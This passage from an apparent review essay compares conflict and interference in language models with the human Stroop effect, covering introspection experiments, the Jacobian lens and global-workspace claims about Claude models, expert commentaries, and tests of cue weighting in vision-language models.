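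An answer can also be impossible to select even though the vocabulary contains it. *a mechanistic explanation for solidgoldmagikarp like tokens* examines such "unspeakable" tokens. A token can have the highest logit only if some final vector x satisfies

u(token) · x > u(other) · x for every other token.

The analysis uses linear programming to search for such a vector, which may not exist. For example, if a token's row is the average of two other rows, its logit is always the average of theirs and can never be higher than both. A model that always outputs the highest-scoring token would never output this one, however clearly the earlier layers represented it.

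Unlike the seahorse emoji, an unspeakable token has a logit, so researchers can compute its margin over the highest-scoring other token. The geometry of the output step keeps that margin from ever being positive, so a negative margin wouldn't show that the model had retrieved a competing answer.

### Detecting a problem before writing it

The seahorse loop and the restarts under steering can both begin when the model reads the wrong words in its output. To test for earlier detection, Lindsey told Claude models that he could add "thoughts" to their activations and asked whether they detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an added thought before naming it, and then named it correctly. This order meant that the model couldn't have inferred the added thought from a word it had already written.

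Opus 4.1 detected added concepts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no vector added, it never claimed to detect one. The vectors also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

When Lindsey added the vectors in later layers, the model sometimes detected them only after writing the word. In one reply it denied detecting anything, mentioned "amphitheaters" while describing its normal state, and then called this odd. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting a vector before writing the word when the vector was added about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, the same kind of vector had no effect on the prefill test, so the model may use different mechanisms for the two tasks.

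*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reproduced early detection in large open models. The models often detected that something was wrong but couldn't identify what, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Detection of this kind might make a model check its answer, but it wouldn't identify the right one.

The evidence from other models is mixed. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false positives, and the results were strongest when models responded in their trained role as an assistant. The post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports failing to reproduce Lindsey's result, which suggests that size and assistant training aren't enough on their own to produce it.

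A model may also detect an added concept without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model denied that anyone had added a concept to its earlier context, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its guesses about which of nine concepts was present also carried more information, 1.05 bits instead of 0.62. Perfect guesses would carry about 3.17 bits if the nine concepts were equally common, so the model still often guessed wrong.

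A model may notice an added vector only because the vector is unusual, so noticing one doesn't show that the model can detect a conflict between two answers. Lindsey's prefill question could help test for that ability. Suppose a model has to answer from a passage that gives London as the capital of Poland, but is about to write Warsaw. A researcher could prefill London and ask whether the model meant to say it. If the model only checks the text, it should accept London, because the passage makes that the correct answer. If it consults its own earlier prediction, it should call London an accident.

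## Whether human interference explains what the networks do

Many of these experiments take their names from psychology. If a model gets fewer ink colours right when the word names a different colour, calling this a Stroop effect describes the result without explaining it. We can learn about the model's mechanism from the comparison with humans if a theory of the human effect predicts something that the scores don't already imply, such as an internal structure or the effect of an intervention. The prediction should also be one that could fail, and that we wouldn't have made anyway from knowing how transformers work.

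In the 1990 Stroop network, colour naming is the weaker pathway and depends more on the task unit than reading does. If a language model works similarly, disabling whatever carries the instruction should damage colour naming more than reading, a prediction that doesn't follow from error rates on the ordinary task.

Choosing a human theory to apply to the networks is difficult because interference doesn't seem to be a single mechanism even in people. In *Different electrophysiological signatures of similarity-induced and Stroop-like interference in language production*, Pinet and Nozari (2023) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people repeatedly named two pictures. In some blocks the pictures were related in meaning or sound, and in others people had to swap the two names, for example calling a cat "dog" and a dog "cat". Swapping resembles the Stroop task because the familiar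 name competes with the required one.

Both manipulations caused interference, but the electrical effect of swapping was sustained and opposite in polarity to that of related pictures. Pinet and Nozari also measured how similar the patterns of activity were. Swapping first raised the similarity, then lowered it from about 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared, whereas related pictures raised it until the person spoke. They conclude that people don't use Stroop-like control to resolve interference from similarity. But scalp recordings can't identify the mechanisms, and swapping also gives people an extra rule to remember.

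This distinction suggests a test for networks. A prompt that redefines "doctor" as "forest" is like the swapped names, because a new response has to replace a familiar one. The missing seahorse emoji is closer to interference from similarity, because the fish and horse emojis each partly match it. If the human distinction also holds in networks, disabling components that help with redefined words should have little effect on choices between similar items.

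### The Jacobian lens and the global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used global workspace theory, a theory of human cognition, to look for structure inside Anthropic's Claude models. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly run in parallel and without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Practised operations can run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

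Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an intermediate activation would affect what the model says later. For each layer k, they compute a matrix of these effects,

J(k) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t),

over positions t, the same and later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts. They then read an activation h by applying the matrix before the model's usual output step:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J(k) · h)).

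The logit lens is the special case in which J(k) changes nothing. Averaging over many contexts picks out words the model is disposed to output at some point, even if not immediately. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call the space of such combinations of directions the J-space.

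To test whether the model uses a concept, they swap its direction with another. If an activation has 3 units along the direction for "Spanish" and 0.5 along the one for "French", the swap gives it 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything else unchanged. They applied this swap while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on tasks about a Spanish passage:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
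| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it.

In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. Numbers were almost absent from the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the model was asked how many characters the line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

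Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position. When they did this over enough layers, accuracy fell to near zero on two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. This is causal evidence that some tasks depend on these directions much more than others, which can't be inferred from the intact model's accuracy.

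The label "automatic" is less well supported. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automaticity in a language model could be defined as independence from the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. Comparing models with people requires a separate measure of automaticity, such as the amount of practice.

### Responses to the workspace claim

Anthropic invited three responses and published them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The most favourable is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They call Anthropic's work a landmark because it makes the theory testable in a mechanism that researchers can edit, and they are impressed that the structure emerged without anyone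 designing it. They also had several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which ran some of the new analyses in response to their questions.

They have reservations about how closely the two systems match. Their theory predicts specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in units that also carry other information. Its apparent capacity of 25 concepts is much larger than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. Later tests with lists of unrelated words found only about six present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. The figure of 25 probably includes related words for the same idea, counted separately.

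Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, think the evidence strongly supports a set of privileged representations but not yet a unified workspace. The representations might become accessible through separate mechanisms and have little influence on one another. Gurnee and colleagues also selected the directions for their effect on later words, so we should expect those directions to have unusually wide influence. In the traditional theory, the workspace connects separate modules, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the rest of the model consists of such modules.

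Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, expects something similar without relying on neuroscience. A model that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to store the 7 somewhere, and if many parts of the network need the same concept, sharing a direction for it is efficient. Nanda finds the evidence for such a working memory convincing but has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. His argument weakens the case for the analogy more than a failed experiment would, because it predicts much of the same structure from general principles of computation.

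His team also tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping directions had a weak positive effect on the model's reports. The results on multilingual prompts replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not. He thinks this may be because his team made mistakes or because the model is less capable. For two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, possibly because the questions were too easy.

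### Whether practice sets the strength of the prior

Unequal practice was enough to produce Stroop's asymmetry in the 1990 network, but the evidence from language models is mixed. Facts about frequently mentioned countries were harder to override in Pythia models, but not consistently in a wider range of models. Most of the vision models tested on both word reading and colour naming did about equally well on each.

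Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests that Claude can continue a Spanish passage automatically because it has practised this on a huge amount of text. That is plausible, but translation is presumably common in training text too, and removing the J-space lowered Sonnet 4.5's translation score well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The amount of practice alone therefore doesn't obviously explain why continuing a passage is automatic while translation relies on the J-space.

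Whether a model needs a cue to identify its task may matter more than how often the cue appears in training. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, studied models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, one model carried out the instructed task on 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout of objects also identified the task, the success rate with a changed instruction was 0%. Training a single model on both kinds of scene gave similar rates, 98% and 0%. A model from another family followed the changed instruction on 28% of the same trials and completed neither task on 42%, so the result depends on how researchers train the model.

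This makes sense if training changes the weights only to reduce errors. When the layout already predicts the correct action, learning to follow the instruction doesn't reduce errors further. The 1990 network also learned from its errors, but Cohen and colleagues trained it on words and colours separately, so neither could make the other redundant. Its result therefore depends on practice in which the network needs the cue, and counting how often a fact or word appears in the training data may not show whether the network needed it.

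A better test would adapt the experiment in which people learned colour names for unfamiliar shapes. Researchers could teach a model these names and measure interference in both directions at several points in training. Practice should reverse the direction of interference, as it did in people. If practice also makes a task automatic in the sense of workspace theory, naming the shapes should gradually stop depending on the J-space.

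### Where the conflict ends

A network might settle a conflict while it interprets the input or only when it chooses a response. Gurnee and colleagues studied the earlier stage by replacing a country name's embedding with a mixture of two:

e = (1 − α) · e(B) + α · e(A).

The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a mixture of two countries, A and B. In the early layers, the activation moved gradually from B to A as α, the weight on A, increased. From about 38% of the way through the network onward, the activation stayed close to B until α reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to A.

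Dehaene and Naccache had asked for this kind of evidence. They use "ignition" to mean the sudden amplification and spread of brain activity when a person becomes conscious of a stimulus, and they still consider ignition in the model incompletely demonstrated. A single unit with a steep response curve can switch abruptly, so an abrupt switch doesn't require two representations to inhibit each other. The mixture is also one ambiguous word, whereas a Stroop stimulus clearly presents two pieces of information.

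Another experiment they proposed is closer to the Stroop task. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as France in a description of croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either that concept or a different one from the same category. Dehaene and Naccache report that removing the concept's direction from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say it under both instructions. Removing it from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept when asked, but when asked for a different one, the model wrongly named the original concept about five times as often.

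This is the best example here of a human task that led to an informative intervention. The behaviour doesn't imply that an early representation is needed to avoid a word but not to name it. Dehaene and Naccache compare the early representation to the prefrontal cortex, which helps people suppress a habitual response. But the representation may only identify which word to avoid, while other components suppress it. Activation patching could test this by restoring the early representation and disabling those components.

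In other cases, part of the conflict occurs much later in the network. GPT-2 small's suppressing heads, for example, are close to the output. A model can therefore resolve a word's meaning early and still have opposing contributions to its output near the end. Psychologists disagree about where Stroop interference arises in people, so finding conflict at several stages in a network only weakly supports the analogy.

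### Whether a conflict signal recruits control

Conflict monitoring predicts more specifically that a network should detect when incompatible responses are active and then strengthen the task-relevant one. Gurnee and colleagues found a possible signal of conflict in Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then prefilled its reply with the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" was strongly present in the lens. It was much weaker when they prefilled the preferred option or a factual error.

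The signal did not lead to a correction. In 88% of cases the model argued for the option it had not preferred, and in 11% it ended the reply. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say it had no preferences. After factual errors and choices that clearly contradicted another person's stated views, it argued for the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Words such as "false" and "although" also appeared in the lens on those prompts, but that doesn't show that they caused the corrections.

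"BUT" was also much weaker in the version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so it may reflect a departure from the assistant's preferences rather than conflict between responses in general.

A similar problem arises when the model is told to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, but neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself might produce these words, whether or not the model follows it. In Hu's experiment on consecutive Stroop conflicts, removing the features that responded to conflict also left most of the benefit of the first conflict intact.

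Researchers could test for recruitment directly. If it occurs, adding the "BUT" direction after a prefill should make the model change course more often, and removing the directions for "false" and "although" after a factual error should make it correct itself less often. Researchers could also use the lens to test Botvinick's formula more closely than output probabilities allow. If the formula holds, a larger product of two directions' strengths on one trial should predict a larger margin for the required answer on the next.

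### Whether conflict takes time

People usually resolve a Stroop conflict by taking longer to respond. A transformer can't delay a token this way, because it has to produce one after its last layer, however close the logits of the two competing tokens are.

This difference may explain part of the gap on the plain-text Stroop task, where conflict reduced accuracy much more in models than in people. Giving people a strict deadline would make the comparison fairer. If fixed depth causes the gap, a short deadline should make people's errors more like the models'.

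Layers may still partly play the role of time. Gurnee and colleagues tracked Claude Opus 4.5 as it solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the lens, 21 reached the top rank about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later and 49 in the final layers. If conflict also takes up layers, the required answer should reach the top rank later on conflicting prompts than on matched neutral ones. This delay could leave fewer layers for further steps, so conflict should hurt performance most on problems that already need many steps.

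Dehaene and Naccache regard the model's lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain, where loops keep a representation active. They suggest that successive layers and the model's own written output may partly compensate. The arithmetic supports the idea about layers. On maths problems, removing the J-space did much less damage when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, which supports the idea about writing. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replace information that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

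Written reasoning should therefore help more with conflicting prompts than with congruent ones, but it doesn't guarantee a resolution. In the triangle problem, Opus 4.6 had plenty of room to write and kept returning to 48. The learned answer can influence each new token the model writes, whereas a person can hesitate silently without committing to anything.

### What matching scores can show

Researchers who give cognitive tests to models often argue that similar problems lead to similar solutions. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for any system that has to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on its own processing. Prabhakaran and colleagues' account of interference as a drawback of responding quickly could apply to networks as well as brains. On this view, human experiments are useful even where the hardware differs, because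 researchers can use them to decide what to look for in a network, as with the avoidance test.

The opposing argument is that the same score can have unrelated causes. In a text version of the Stroop task, a model may handle some colour words worse because its vocabulary splits them into several tokens. In an image version, the encoder may represent printed words more strongly than ink colour, as CLIP's does, before any language model produces an answer. A model may also have been trained on descriptions of the Stroop effect and reproduce the errors associated with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, recognised the test without being told what it was.

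Spacing out the letters of every word would help test these explanations, because it would change the tokens but leave the conflict in place. Models also make Stroop errors in the text version, so image encoding can't be the only cause. The models gave the competing word far more often than people did, so they probably aren't simply imitating people's answers. They might instead be exaggerating an effect they have read about. Testing them with newly invented colour names would help rule this out, because no training text could describe the errors people make with those names.

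A quantitative human rule provides a stricter test than a similar drop in accuracy. When two cues disagree, people tend to weight each by its reliability. If the cues have independent errors with standard deviations σ(A) and σ(B), the ideal weight on A is

w(A) = (1/σ(A)²) / (1/σ(A)² + 1/σ(B)²).

If A's standard deviation is 1 and the other's is 2, A should get 80% of the weight. If blurring A raises its standard deviation to 2, its weight should fall to 50%.

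Xie and Alanwar compared six vision-language models with this ideal. The models weighted the cues in the right order, but their weights changed only 11% to 82% as much as they should have. In the example, that would mean a fall of about 3 to 25 points instead of 30. Many answers also copied the text. The models would have appeared to behave like people in a test that checked only whether they relied more on the clearer cue.
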